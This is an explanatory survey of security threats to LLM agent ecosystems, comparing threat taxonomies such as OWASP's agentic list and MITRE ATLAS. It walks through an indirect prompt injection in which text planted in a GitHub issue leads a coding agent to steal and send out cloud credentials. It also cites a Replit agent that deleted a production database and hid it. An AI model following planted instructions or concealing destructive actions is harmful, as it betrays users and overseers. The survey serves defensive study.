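# Security threats to LLM agent ecosystems: classification, coverage gaps, hidden assumptions and design principles

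## The parts of an agent ecosystem and where trust passes between them

An LLM agent is a large language model that plans steps and carries them out through tools, using each result to decide what to do next. A tool is a function or service the model can call, such as a shell, a browser or an email account. An agent ecosystem is one or more agents plus everything they depend on: tools, stored memory, the computers they run on, the registries (public catalogues) from which users install extensions, other agents, and people. The most familiar agents are coding assistants such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, which can both run on a programmer's own machine and change the files there.

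Research on the security of these systems asks what an attacker can achieve by controlling one part, for instance a web page that the agent reads. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Clawed and Dangerous*, reviewed 50 papers and defined an "open agentic system" by five properties:

- A language model acts as the planner, turning what the user wants into a sequence of actions at run time.
- External tools or skills can cause side effects such as file changes, shell commands and network requests. (A skill is a packaged set of instructions, often with code, that a third party writes and a user installs.)
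- A memory layer keeps information from one use to the next.
- Actions run with real privileges on the user's machine, in the cloud, or both.
- Outside developers can add tools that work inside the same zone of trust.

These are better treated as typical features than as strict requirements. Chen and colleagues list the coding agent Aider among such systems but mark it as having neither memory nor third-party extensions. Many outside tools connect to agents through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that lets an agent's host program discover and call external tool servers. Public registries list tens of thousands of these servers.

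In March 2026, Chen and colleagues collected figures on how widely sixteen systems were used, including more than 20 million users for GitHub Copilot, over a million daily users for the code editor Cursor, and more than 1,000 companies for Devin, a cloud agent for software engineering. The figures come from press reports, company disclosures and marketplace counts. They measure different things, so a total would mean little, and they are probably too low for late 2026.

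### One harmless run

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to summarise a project's recent GitHub issues and update the documentation to match. In this version of the example, nobody is hostile.

The request goes first to the host program, the ordinary software around the model. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, by OpenAI engineer Bolin (2026), explains that the Codex host then assembles a prompt from base instructions, a definition of every available tool, a description of the sandbox (the restricted environment for shell commands), any standing instructions from configuration files, the current folder, and finally the developer's one-sentence message.

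The model responds to a prompt with either a final message or a request for a tool call. Here it first produces a plan and then a call to fetch the recent issues. The call is only text, a tool name with arguments, and nothing outside the model has changed yet. The host program can run the call, ask the developer for approval first, or reject it. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* describes a manual mode in which the program asks for approval before editing files or running shell commands.

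The host runs the call and gets back the text of a dozen issues. It appends that text to the prompt and queries the model again. The prompt now contains text written by strangers alongside the developer's request.

After receiving the issues, the model requests the documentation files and then proposes edits, which the host applies to the files on the developer's disk. Bolin points out that changes like these are often a coding agent's main output, and that the closing message mostly signals the end of the turn. Claude Code takes a snapshot of each file before editing it, so the developer can undo the changes. The snapshots cover only files, so they couldn't reopen a GitHub issue if the agent had also closed one.

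In the last step, the agent writes to memory. Claude Code automatically saves what it has learned, such as the developer's preferences, and loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of those notes at the start of each session. A remark saved during documentation work today can therefore appear in the prompt for an unrelated task next month.

*Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026) describes all this as a continuous loop, in which a compromise at one point can persist through later rounds. It also treats the agent's goal and its record of progress as a separate component. An attacker who alters either can make the agent do something entirely different while its reasoning stays sound. If one of the issues had contained planted instructions, the same ordinary-looking steps could have sent the developer's cloud credentials to a stranger, which is the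 scenario Chen and colleagues open with. This kind of attack, in which an agent follows instructions planted in content it reads, is known as indirect prompt injection.

### Seven trust boundaries

A trust boundary is a point where information or authority passes between parties that should not trust each other fully. Chen and colleagues define seven of these boundaries, and the documentation run crosses all of them.

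| Boundary | What passes across it | In the documentation run |
|---|---|---|
| User and agent | A request in ordinary language, often incomplete | "Update the documentation" leaves open which pages |
| Content and agent | Web pages, documents, tool outputs | The issue text enters the prompt |
| Planning and execution | A proposed action, which becomes a real one | The host program runs the proposed edit |
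| Agent and tool | A call that fits the tool's declared interface, though the tool may do more than it declares | The agent relies on the issue-fetching tool to fetch issues and do nothing else |
| Runtime and host | Access to files, network and credentials | The edit reaches the developer's disk |
| Memory and future sessions | Stored notes | A note on preferred style loads next month |
| Supply chain and organisation | Skills, plugins and tool servers from outside | The developer installed the GitHub tool server some time ago |

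The last crossing happened before the run began, which makes it easy to forget. A single step can also cross several boundaries at once.

A trust boundary may have no control enforcing it. Bolin notes that the Codex sandbox applies only to Codex's own shell tool, and that tools from MCP servers must enforce their own limits. In this run, the boundary between runtime and host may therefore be guarded or unguarded depending on which tool makes the edit, and the developer may never see which tool that is.

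None of the seven boundaries is specifically for messages between agents, even though Chen and colleagues count the abuse of delegation among agents as a type of failure. Baek and colleagues include a boundary between agents because they sort boundaries by who or what is on the other side (people, other agents, tools and services, the environment). This boundary matters as soon as a coding agent hands part of the work to a subagent.

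### Whose instructions count

A principal is a party whose instructions an agent may follow. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) gives the typical order of authority, from highest to lowest, as developer, operator, user and environment. The developer builds the model or agent. The operator deploys it and decides which tools it can reach, the user gives it tasks, and the environment is whatever the agent reads while doing them. When two instructions conflict, the agent should follow the one from the party with more authority. The programmer in the documentation run is the user in this scheme, even if their job title is "developer", and the GitHub issues are part of the environment.

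OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) gives a similar order for the company's own models: system, developer, user, tool. The developer is someone building a product on the model, roughly Chu's operator. In the paper's maths tutor example, the developer tells the model to help without giving away the answer, but the user pleads for it. The model should begin factoring the equation with the user and leave the solution to them.

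Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), the company's account of how its models should behave, names three kinds of principal: Anthropic, operators and users. This order of trust is not strict, since users keep some entitlements that operators cannot override. Anthropic deliberately leaves the environment off the list because it wants the model to treat instructions inside tool results, documents and search results as information. It wants an agent to treat reports from the subagents it dispatches the same way.

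If the environment is not a principal, an instruction from a web page has no authority, even when nothing contradicts it. In a pure ranking that includes the environment, the instruction is overridden only when it conflicts with one from a higher-ranked source. A developer who asks for a documentation update has probably not forbidden the agent to send email, so the ranking would let the agent follow a web page's instruction to send one. OpenAI covers this case with a further rule that the model should ignore malicious instructions in tool output, but the model then has to recognise which instructions are malicious.

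Both companies describe what they train their models to do, not limits that software enforces. According to Chu, most agent implementations treat input from the environment as highly trusted although it should rank last, a failure Chu calls "principal trust inversion". Chu adds two kinds of actor that do not fit neatly into the ranking: peer agents, and supply-chain actors such as publishers of packages and tool servers. A malicious operator and a malicious package author require different controls, so one ranking is not enough to decide every question of trust.

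### Terms from older security work

A confused deputy is a program that uses its own authority on behalf of someone who lacks it. The term comes from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy*, which tells a nearly true story about a compiler at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. The compiler also had permission to write to the system's billing file, which users could not modify. University of Texas at Austin's *Confused Deputy* describes an attack in which a user names the billing file as the debugging file. The operating system checks whether the compiler may write there, the check succeeds, and the debugging output overwrites the billing records.

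An agent that reads strangers' text while holding a programmer's permissions is in much the same position as the compiler. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, thinks the agent's position is worse, because engineers can repair a classical confused deputy, whereas a language model is "inherently confusable" and they can only reduce the likelihood of an attack and the damage it does.

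The compiler's problem came from ambient authority, the permissions a program inherits from the account it runs under, whether or not the task needs them. Coding agents have a lot of it. Anthropic tells users that Claude Code can run any command they could run themselves. The documentation task needs to read some issues and write to one folder, but the same account may also have access to the programmer's other projects and saved keys. The alternative is a capability, an explicit permission for a named action on a named resource, usually with a time limit, such as permission to write to the documentation folder for the next hour. With capabilities, Hardy's user would have had to give the compiler an open handle to the debugging file instead of a file name, and a user without write access to the billing file could not have obtained a handle for writing to it.

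A reference monitor is a component that checks every requested action against a policy before the action happens. In the documentation run, it would sit between the model's tool calls and the tools, allow an edit to the documentation folder, and refuse to open the programmer's keys. According to Anthropic, Claude Code now starts interactive terminal sessions in an automatic mode, where a classifier reviews most actions and blocks the risky ones. That classifier alone is not a reference monitor, because it doesn't review every action.

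The trusted computing base is the set of parts that must work correctly for a system's security guarantees to hold. A phone's operating system belongs to this base because nothing on the phone can contain it if it is malicious. Apps are outside the base because the operating system can contain them. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), by researchers at Google and six other organisations, applies the same division to agents. It places the host's operating system, the sandbox, the policy and the reference monitor inside the base, and the model and most tools outside it. The guarantees therefore have to hold whatever the model requests.

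Information flow control means labelling data by source and sensitivity and restricting where labelled data may go. For example, an agent could be allowed to use a password to run a test but not to send it to an outside server. Provenance is a verifiable record of where an item came from and what produced it. An agent can rarely trace an instruction to its source the way a browser can usually trace a script to the address it came from.

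### Four assumptions that weaken

A hidden assumption is an unstated, unchecked property of a component that a design or test relies on. Chen and colleagues identify four assumptions of conventional security engineering that weaken once a model chooses actions at run time.

The most basic assumption is that someone can specify acceptable behaviour in advance. An Android developer writes an app for a fixed set of tasks and lists the permissions it needs, and the user decides whether to accept them. As *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* points out, an agent has no such developer. The user describes each task in ordinary language, and the task can change as the work goes on. "Update the documentation" leaves unclear whether the agent may delete an obsolete page or publish the result, and a policy that suits this task would be wrong for the next one. Model makers have a similar problem. OpenAI's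 *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) compares the company's published rules for its models to a written constitution, which cannot anticipate every case.

Checking an agent before release also provides less assurance than checking ordinary software. Chen and colleagues argue that no limited set of tests can rule out unsafe behaviour when tasks, tools and context are all open-ended. OpenAI acknowledges a similar limit for training, because real use includes many rare cases that appear only at scale. Ordinary software also receives untested inputs, but a reviewer can read its branches before it ships. An agent puts its steps together during the run, partly from text that did not exist at review time, such as a newly filed issue.

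Chen and colleagues also argue that conventional practice treats compromise as exceptional, whereas operators of agents should expect misuse and partial compromise and manage them. This somewhat overstates the contrast, because security researchers have long studied how to build secure systems from unreliable components, and *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* bases its whole argument on that work. Agents are new in that the unreliable component chooses the actions. David C concludes that a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk may not be a good use for a language model.

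Finally, older privilege models assume stable delegation, in which the parties and each transfer of authority are clear. In the documentation run, the programmer's request becomes a plan, and the plan becomes a tool call. The call may go to a server that holds its own GitHub credentials, and a note in memory may steer a different task later. Authority can widen at each of these steps without anyone deciding that it should, so the eventual change to a file may only loosely match what the user asked for.

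Part of the conventional approach still applies. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* proposes specifying forbidden actions and data flows while leaving the model's behaviour unspecified, so an attempt that the reference monitor blocks does not count as a violation. A small monitor is ordinary software that engineers can review and test before release. However, it can enforce its policy perfectly even when the policy doesn't match what the user meant, and how to verify that match is still an open research problem.

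## How threats are classified

Chen and colleagues describe the credential theft from the documentation run in more detail. The planted instructions are in a code comment in one of the GitHub issues. The agent mistakes them for part of its task, reads the developer's cloud credentials from disk, and sends the credentials out using a web request tool. Nobody notices for days because every tool call in the logs looks normal.

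A security team could classify this theft in at least five ways, depending on which published scheme it used, and the choice affects which fix the team thinks of first. Two of the schemes are catalogues that practitioners maintain, and the other three come from 2026 research surveys.

### OWASP's ten risks

OWASP, a non-profit known for its "Top 10" lists of software security risks, released a Top 10 for Agentic Applications in December 2025 through its GenAI Security Project. According to OWASP (2025), the list took more than a year to develop, with input from over 100 researchers, practitioners, user organisations and vendors. A review board with members from bodies such as the US standards institute NIST and Britain's Alan Turing Institute then evaluated the list. In *Agentic Security*, the list's co-lead Sotiropoulos (2026) also names Airbus, JPMorgan and Britain's National Cyber Security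 Centre among the participants in a public consultation.

| Entry | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| ASI01 Agent Goal Hijack | Planted text steers the agent towards someone else's objective | EchoLeak: an email led Microsoft's Copilot to leak data without a click from the user |
| ASI02 Tool Misuse and Exploitation | The agent uses legitimate tools, within its permissions, to harmful effect | Amazon Q, a coding assistant |
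| ASI03 Identity and Privilege Abuse | The agent inherits or passes on more authority than it should | Hypothetical: a powerful GitHub token reaches a less trusted agent |
| ASI04 Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities | Tools, prompts, models or agents loaded at run time carry malicious behaviour | The GitHub MCP exploit |
| ASI05 Unexpected Code Execution | The agent writes or runs unsafe code during a task | Auto-GPT: a web page led the agent to run an attacker's code |
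| ASI06 Memory and Context Poisoning | False content in memory or context steers later behaviour | An attack on Gemini's long-term memory |
| ASI07 Insecure Inter-Agent Communication | Attackers can forge, alter or replay messages between agents | Hypothetical: a fake peer agent with a copied description |
| ASI08 Cascading Failures | One fault spreads through linked agents | Hypothetical: a false alarm makes defence agents shut down a network |
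| ASI09 Human-Agent Trust Exploitation | People approve harmful actions because they trust the agent's account | Hypothetical: an agent wrongly reports that a payment passed its checks |
| ASI10 Rogue Agents | A compromised or misaligned agent departs from its purpose | Replit: a coding agent deleted a production database and hid it |

*OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) calls these risks "the lived experience of the first generation of agentic adopters". That is slightly overstated, since the document names an incident for only six of the ten entries. The hypothetical cases in the table come from Sotiropoulos's slides. At least one of the six incidents, the Auto-GPT case, was a demonstration by a security firm, and the Replit case had no attacker.

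The entries also classify threats by different criteria. ASI04 is based on where a threat came from, ASI08 on how far the damage spreads, and ASI09 on who was fooled. Most real incidents will therefore fit several entries. The credential theft, for example, is a goal hijack (ASI01) in which the agent misused legitimate tools (ASI02) with authority inherited from the developer's account (ASI03).

The list's own examples have the same problem. In Sotiropoulos's description of the GitHub MCP exploit, crafted metadata leads a tool to return suggestions, which the agent takes as guidance and carries out with its own credentials. This closely resembles the planted issue. The list puts the exploit under "supply chain", but "goal hijack" would describe it at least as well.

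Microsoft, whose red team contributed to the list, thinks the entries share the theme that agents fail more through bad outcomes than bad output. This seems right and is probably more useful to most readers than the exact boundaries between entries.

In September 2026, OWASP released a new edition of its older Top 10, which covers applications built on language models (OWASP, 2026). It tested its experts' judgement against thousands of real incidents before the release. The launch announcements for the agentic list describe expert review and example incidents but no comparable test. In the new edition, "excessive agency", roughly giving a model more power to act than it needs, rose from sixth place in 2025 to third. The edition also maps its entries to the agentic list and to other frameworks, including MITRE's ATLAS.

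### What ATLAS records

MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of what attackers do to AI systems. A tactic in ATLAS is the attacker's aim at one stage of an attack, such as stealing data, and a technique is a way of achieving it. According to MITRE's *Updates* (2025), the September 2025 release contained 15 tactics, 66 techniques, 46 sub-techniques, 26 mitigations and 33 case studies. It included new techniques for agents, developed with the security company Zenity.

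That release also began grading techniques by the evidence that they work. A "feasible" technique, for example, has worked in a research or academic setting. OWASP's list has no such grading, so a reader can't tell from an entry alone whether a risk is common or has only appeared in a laboratory.

ATLAS has grown quickly since then and now has monthly releases. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that a project with 16 companies helped add more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques, over 10 mitigations and over 20 case studies. Agents were a major focus, though not the only one. Some of these additions may already be in the September 2025 totals, so the two sets of figures shouldn't be added together.

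In ATLAS, the credential theft becomes a sequence:

1. The attacker plants the text. The closest technique is the one in MITRE's *AI Agent Tool Data Poisoning*, where an attacker puts malicious content in a place from which an agent's tool will retrieve it.
2. The agent collects the keys. This resembles AI Agent Tool Credential Harvesting, which Zenity lists among the additions in the first ATLAS update of 2026.
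3. The agent sends the keys out. This is Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation, from Zenity's earlier round of contributions.

MITRE's *AI Agent Tool Poisoning* describes a separate technique, in which attackers alter a tool the agent already uses, for instance by changing its description or redirecting its output. This technique doesn't apply to the theft, because the GitHub tool worked as intended and only its data was malicious. OWASP's treatment of the GitHub MCP exploit doesn't clearly distinguish between an altered tool and a working tool with malicious data.

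Mapping attacks as sequences of steps helps defenders see which steps different attacks share. In February 2026 MITRE mapped incidents involving OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can work without continuous human oversight. *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques* (Sundar, 2026) describes how the team drew the incidents as attack flows and looked for "chokepoint" techniques on which attackers rely. Blocking a chokepoint could stop several attacks that start in different ways.

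In October 2026, MITRE also added AI-focused and AI-enabled techniques to ATT&CK, its older catalogue of attacks on conventional systems, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2026).

ATLAS describes what an attacker does, so it poorly fits a case like Replit's, where there was no attacker. A sequence of techniques also doesn't show why a documentation task had access to cloud keys. That access resulted from an engineering decision or, more likely, from nobody having made one.

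### The same theft as an engineering failure

Chen and colleagues built their six-dimensional scheme around such decisions and use it to classify both research papers and incidents.

| Dimension | Question | Labels |
|---|---|---|
| Failure mode | What went wrong? | The nine modes listed below |
| Lifecycle phase | At which stage of engineering? | Specification, design, implementation, testing, deployment, operations |
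| Trust boundary | Where did information or authority cross? | The seven boundaries in the previous section |
| Capability surface | What could the agent affect? | Files, shell and processes, network, browser, credentials, cloud resources, code repositories, memory stores, physical actuators |
| Control locus | Where does the defence act? | Prompt, planner, tool, runtime, supply chain, audit, governance |
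| Evidence type | What supports the claim? | Survey, benchmark, prototype, empirical study, deployment experience, formal model |

The nine failure modes are:

- **Indirect prompt injection:** hostile content from a document or tool output steers the planner.
- **Instruction confusion:** ambiguous or conflicting instructions lead the planner to break a constraint.
- **Tool misuse:** the agent uses a tool beyond its intended purpose, as a confused deputy.
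- **Memory poisoning:** corrupted stored information influences later behaviour.
- **Supply-chain compromise:** a malicious or vulnerable skill, plugin or tool server enters the ecosystem.
- **Privilege escalation and sandbox escape:** the agent or a tool gets access that nobody granted it.
- **Side-effect amplification:** harmless actions add up to a harmful chain.
- **Multi-agent delegation abuse:** one agent manipulates another through delegation, collusion or leaked information.
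- **Governance failure:** a vulnerability persists because revocation is weak, policies drift or nobody responds to incidents.

These overlap, as OWASP's entries do. The other dimensions separate things that a single label would merge. For example, a trust boundary is where control passes, while a capability surface is what the agent can reach after that. One tool call may cross a single trust boundary but reach files, a shell and a repository.

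Chen and colleagues interpret the credential theft in two ways. In the conventional interpretation, it is an indirect prompt injection at the boundary between content and agent. The natural remedies are then stronger prompts, input filters and further model training, all of which try to stop the model from obeying the planted text.

In their interpretation, three engineering failures contributed. The specification did not limit file access to the project folder, so the agent could read keys unrelated to the task. At deployment, the developer installed the tool server without checking its origin or reviewing its declared capabilities. In operations, the logs recorded the tool calls separately but did not link the reading of credentials to the web request that followed. The remedies are a rule that denies access to credential files, signed and reviewed tool declarations, and logs that trace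 each action to its source.

The specification failure is the most convincing explanation for the theft. If the agent could not have read the keys, it could not have leaked them, even if the text in the issue had completely misled it. The deployment failure is a weaker explanation, because the hostile text came from the issue and the tool server worked as intended, so a perfect signature on the server would have made no difference. A review might have helped if it had led someone to restrict where the web-request tool could send data, but the lack of that restriction is also a specification failure. With better logs, the theft would have been discovered sooner but not prevented.

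The contrast between the lifecycle reading and attack-type labels is also somewhat exaggerated. A label such as "prompt injection" suggests filtering the input, but a team can still add other defenses. Sotiropoulos classifies EchoLeak under goal hijack and still recommends least privilege (giving the agent only the permissions it needs), usage monitoring and separation of duties alongside content checks. The lifecycle reading does make it hard to skip the question about permissions, which a team using attack-type labels has to remember to ask.

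Chen and colleagues define six phases, but when they sort papers by phase, they use three categories that are not among the six (execution, input and memory) and leave out specification. Evidence type makes sense as a way to classify papers but not incidents.

The scheme also has no dimension for the attacker's position or knowledge, or for how long an attack takes to take effect, though the boundary between memory and future sessions captures some of that delay. Attacks on the model's training are outside its scope.

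### Layers and delays

Chu's Layered Attack Surface Model covers training-time attacks and classifies threats along two axes. One is delay, and the other is a stack of seven layers, each of which relies on something it does not verify.

| Layer | What it takes on trust | Example threats | Example defences |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 Foundation | The model's weights and safety training | Jailbreaks, backdoors | Safety training, red-teaming |
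| L2 Cognitive | The agent's own reasoning | Hijacked plans, reward hacking | Checking plans, auditing reasoning |
| L3 Memory | Whatever the agent retrieves | Memory poisoning, privacy leaks | Access control, provenance tracking |
| L4 Tool execution | Tool outputs as facts about the world | Indirect prompt injection, privilege escalation | Output filters, sandboxes, least privilege |
| L5 Coordination | Messages from other agents | Abused trust, collusion | Signed messages, collusion detection |
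| L6 Ecosystem | Installed tools, packages and models | Poisoned tool servers, compromised dependencies | Code signing, component inventories |
| L7 Governance | Logs as a faithful record of the agent's intent | Gaps in accountability, gradual misalignment | Monitoring, regulation |

L1 and L2 run on the same neural network, but Chu separates them because an attacker can either change the weights during training or feed the finished model a false premise, and the two attacks need different defences.

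Chu's coding rules set tests for assigning attacks to layers. An attack belongs to the coordination layer if it needs at least two communicating agents, and to the ecosystem layer if the compromise was in place before the agent started running. Memory attacks have a step that writes something and a later step that reads it.

The time classes depend on the gap between planting an attack and its harmful effect:

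- **T1, instantaneous:** both happen within one call to the model.
- **T2, session-persistent:** the effect comes later in the same session.
- **T3, cross-session:** the attack enters stored memory in one session and takes effect in another.
- **T4, not bounded by sessions:** in the dormant form (T4b), the attacker hides something in the model's weights or in a supply-chain component, where it waits for a trigger that may never come. In the drift form (T4a), nobody plants anything, and behaviour shifts gradually as the agent takes in biased material.

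Chu illustrates T3 with a hypothetical customer-support agent. A refund request arrives with an attachment containing hidden text, which the agent stores as a fact about how to treat later requests. Six weeks later, it approves a fraudulent $2,000 refund. Both sessions look routine, and a monitor that examines one session at a time cannot connect them. Sotiropoulos's example of memory poisoning also has effects weeks later. Neither OWASP's list nor Chen and colleagues' failure modes classify attacks by the length of this delay, which determines how long defenders must keep records.

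Drift doesn't fit the definition well. If nobody planted anything, there is no time gap to measure, and Chu calls it infinite. Drift is a real concern, but it is closer to a type of failure than to a length of time.

The credential theft belongs at L4, because the hostile text arrives in a tool's output. Its time class is less obvious. Chu places "all classical prompt injection" in T1, but this attack takes several calls to the model, because the agent reads the issue, asks for the credentials file, receives it and then sends it off. That fits the definition of T2. Chu recommends four controls against indirect prompt injection, which together cover both classes: separating instructions from data, filtering tool outputs, sandboxing tools, and asking for confirmation before irreversible actions.

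Other cases are also hard to classify. Chu reserves T3 for attacks that write to memory, but in a worked example assigns T3 to a study of backdoors trained into a model's weights, while noting that the study involves no memory write.

Chu argues that the grid is a better guide to where defences belong than OWASP's labels. Under OWASP's list for language-model applications, three attacks all counted as prompt injection: a machine-optimised string that defeats safety training, poisoned documents in a knowledge base, and a jailbreak that spreads between agents. Chu places them at L1, L3 and L5, and each needs a different defence.

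This criticism of the label is fair, but Chu compares the grid with an older edition of the list, whose seventh entry was "Insecure Plugin Design". By 2025 the seventh entry was "System Prompt Leakage". The agentic list already has separate entries for goal hijack, memory poisoning and communication between agents, so the grid loses much of its advantage when compared with that newer list.

### Can a defence at one layer detect an attack at another?

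Chu makes the stronger claim that a defence at one layer has zero power to detect an attack at a different layer. If so, an attacker who finds a layer without its own defence can attack it undetected.

The formal version goes as follows. Let $X_i$ be everything observable at layer $i$. A defence $d$ at layer $i$ is "pure" if its alert depends on $X_i$ and nothing else. An attack $a$ is "localised" at layer $j$ if it changes $X_j$ and leaves the probability distribution of what is observable at every other layer as it was. Then, for any two different layers $i$ and $j$,

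$$\Pr[d \text{ alerts} \mid a] = \Pr[d \text{ alerts} \mid \text{no attack}].$$

The attack doesn't change the distribution of $X_i$, and the defence uses only $X_i$, so it raises alerts at the same rate with or without the attack.

This is correct, but it follows almost directly from the definitions, because a detector can't respond to something that doesn't change what it reads. Its importance depends on how often real attacks are localised and real defences are pure.

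Many attacks are not localised. In the credential theft, the planted text enters as tool output. The host program adds it to the prompt, the model's plan changes, the agent requests the credentials file, and the log records the request. A prompt filter, a plan checker, a file-access rule and a log monitor would each have new evidence to check. They might all miss the attack, but the theorem doesn't imply that they must.

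Chu's main text does not account for this. It requires only that the attacker introduces the payload at one layer, and treats that as enough to show that nothing changes at the other layers. The appendix states the stricter condition, which makes the theorem valid but much narrower.

The strict condition excludes many attacks. An attack hidden in memory or in the model's weights must still change what the agent does to steal a file through a tool, and that change is observable at the tool layer. A rule that denies access to credential files works wherever the instruction came from, and it doesn't need to recognise an attack. The main-text claim covers blocking as well as detection, so it is wrong for access rules like this one, which are one of the most useful kinds of control.

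The layers also overlap. Chu describes the material of L1 in one place as trained weights and in another as sequences of tokens, the fragments of text that a model processes. If tokens count, the issue text belongs to L4 when the tool returns it and to L1 when the model reads it. Governance (L7) is a harder case because it is meant to observe the other six layers, and a monitor that reads logs from all of them can't usefully be confined to one layer.

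Chu says that most deployed defences read a single layer, and gives examples such as a filter that flags improbable text. But Chu's table of 15 defence classes assigns five of them, including sandboxing, human review and behaviour monitoring, to two layers each. This suggests that single-layer defences are far from universal, though it doesn't prove it, since a team could run a separate sandbox at each layer.

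Chu acknowledges most of these limits. The theorem doesn't cover defences that read several layers, attacks whose payload spans layers, or training that changes how the model later reasons. It therefore leaves out many of the attacks that worry Chu most. Chu writes that dangerous attacks frequently span several layers at once, and diagrams three such chains.

A defense against one type of threat can miss another. Code signing checks a tool server before anyone runs it. It can't detect a hostile issue filed a month later, because the issue doesn't change the server. In an incident involving a tool server for the email service Postmark, the server blind-copied outgoing messages to someone else. A filter on the text that users type would have found nothing unusual.

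For any proposed control, a designer should ask what data it reads and whether the attack would change that data. The number of layers between the control and the attack is at best a rough guide to the answer.

### A record with four parts

Baek and colleagues give up on putting each threat in one place. They describe it with a record, T = (S, B, P, A), in which every part can hold several labels:

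- **S, the affected surface:** goal and state, reasoning and planning, policy and logic, memory and knowledge, action and tools, infrastructure, supply chain, or governance and oversight.
- **B, the boundary** through which the compromise enters or spreads: between the agent and people, other agents, tools and services, or its environment, plus interfaces with infrastructure, the supply chain and governance.
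- **P, the security property violated:** the integrity of goals, of state and knowledge, of actions and authorisation, or of interactions and trust; oversight and accountability; confidentiality; availability; physical safety.
- **A, the architecture** in which researchers have tested the threat: a single agent, a hierarchy, a pipeline, a group of peers, a changing network, or a multi-agent system of unclear structure.

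For the credential theft, S would be reasoning and planning together with action and tools. B would be the agent-tool boundary, because the issue came through the GitHub tool, though arguably the environment as well. P would include authorisation, trust and confidentiality.

A differs because it describes published experiments, not the incident. Baek and colleagues list tests of this family of threats on single agents and on multi-agent systems whose structure they couldn't classify. A missing label means that none of the studies they mapped to the family tested that architecture, not that the architecture is safe.

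Recording the property separately is useful because the term "prompt injection" covers attacks that cause different kinds of loss. If the same planted text had made the agent delete the project's history, the surface and boundary would have been the same, but the project would have lost availability instead of confidentiality. Baek and colleagues make a similar point with two published evaluations of attacks that pass between agents. In one, tampered messages redirect the agents' behaviour, and in the other an attacker extracts personal data. Sorting by boundary alone would group the two evaluations together, even though they measure different harms.

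The scheme sorts 32 families of threats into three groups.

| Group | Families | What they cover |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | 15 | Hijacked goals, gamed rewards, misalignment, injected instructions, jailbreaks, subverted or endless reasoning, extracted prompts, poisoned memory, leaked data, poisoned or misused tools, privilege escalation |
| Interaction and trust | 11 | Manipulated trust or approval, false identities, spread between agents, corrupted collective decisions, collusion, impersonated tools, abused credentials, manipulated surroundings, physical harm |
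| Systemic and operational | 6 | Exhausted resources, broken isolation, compromised dependencies and updates, weakened oversight |

The 32 families overlap. Token theft appears in one family about abused credentials and in another about broken isolation, and malicious tool registration appears among both the functional and the interaction threats. Baek and colleagues say the groups are meant to aid readability. They also warn that labels in the same row need not have occurred together in any experiment, so a row with three boundaries and two architectures is not evidence for all six combinations.

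The record's biggest omission is the order of events and what caused what, which Baek and colleagues say is deliberate. In one version of the theft, the planted issue leads the agent to leak a GitHub token. In another, an attacker uses an already stolen token to plant the issue, which leads to a further leak. The two could have identical records, but an investigator needs to tell them apart, because cancelling the stolen token in time would have prevented the second attack, while cancelling the leaked token would only limit the damage from the first. ATLAS handles this better, since its users can lay out techniques as a flow.

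The record also omits delay. Baek and colleagues discuss persistence in their text, but a leak that takes seconds and one that takes six weeks could get the same four sets of labels.

### Short lists and grids

A short list suits someone who is just starting. A manager whose company has just found agents running on its network can read ten entries in an afternoon, check whether anyone has thought about each, and use the names when talking to suppliers. Overlap between entries does little harm here, because if the theft falls under goal hijack, tool misuse and inherited authority, all three are worth looking into. Overlap does more harm when companies count incidents, because a company that files each incident under one entry will get different totals from one that files it under every entry that fits, even if both had the same incidents.

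ATLAS is the best fit for incident investigators, who need to reconstruct a sequence of events. Chen and colleagues' phases and control points are more useful to someone designing an agent, because they correspond to decisions that a development team makes. Chu seems to accept that one format can't serve everyone, and offers separate reading paths for designers, researchers, regulators and security practitioners.

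Grids and multi-part records mainly help researchers find combinations that nobody has studied. For that purpose, the rules for filling in the grid matter as much as the grid itself. For example, a backdoored model from a public registry could count as a foundation threat or an ecosystem threat, and Chu assigns ambiguous cases to the lower layer, here the foundation. Some work on ecosystem threats may therefore appear in the foundation row, which would make ecosystem threats look less studied than they are.

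## What frameworks, research and defences cover, and how gaps are counted

A coverage gap is a kind of threat, component or phase that the studies, defences or tests in a stated sample do not address. Researchers look for gaps by counting, and the procedure is much the same whether they count frameworks, papers or defences:

1. They choose a sample, such as every paper that matches certain search terms and passes certain filters.
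2. They choose categories and write rules for assigning items to them.
3. Someone reads each item and codes it, which means assigning it to one or more categories.
4. They add up the items in each category.
5. They read a low total as a gap.

The last and weakest step is concluding from a low count that a threat is understudied. Suppose a review of 100 papers finds 40 on prompt injection and 2 on malicious tool servers. Hardly anyone may have studied malicious servers, but the review may also have left out work published on company blogs, or the reviewers may have classified papers on malicious servers under prompt injection. A count is also low only relative to an expected count, which reviewers often don't state.

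### Sixteen frameworks and 193 threats

Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty (2026), in *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems*, scored 16 security frameworks on a three-point scale against each of 193 threats in nine categories, producing 3,088 scores. The frameworks include NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, MITRE's ATLAS, the work of OWASP's Agentic Security Initiative, and a generative AI toolkit from the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office.

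Of the 16 frameworks, OWASP's agentic work had the highest coverage overall, at 65.3%, and in the design phase. The Pentagon toolkit had the highest coverage for development and operation. No framework covered five of the threats. The weakest categories were non-determinism (an agent may act differently when given the same task twice), with a mean score of 1.231, and data leakage, with 1.340. Nguyen and colleagues had expected an average of at least 2.

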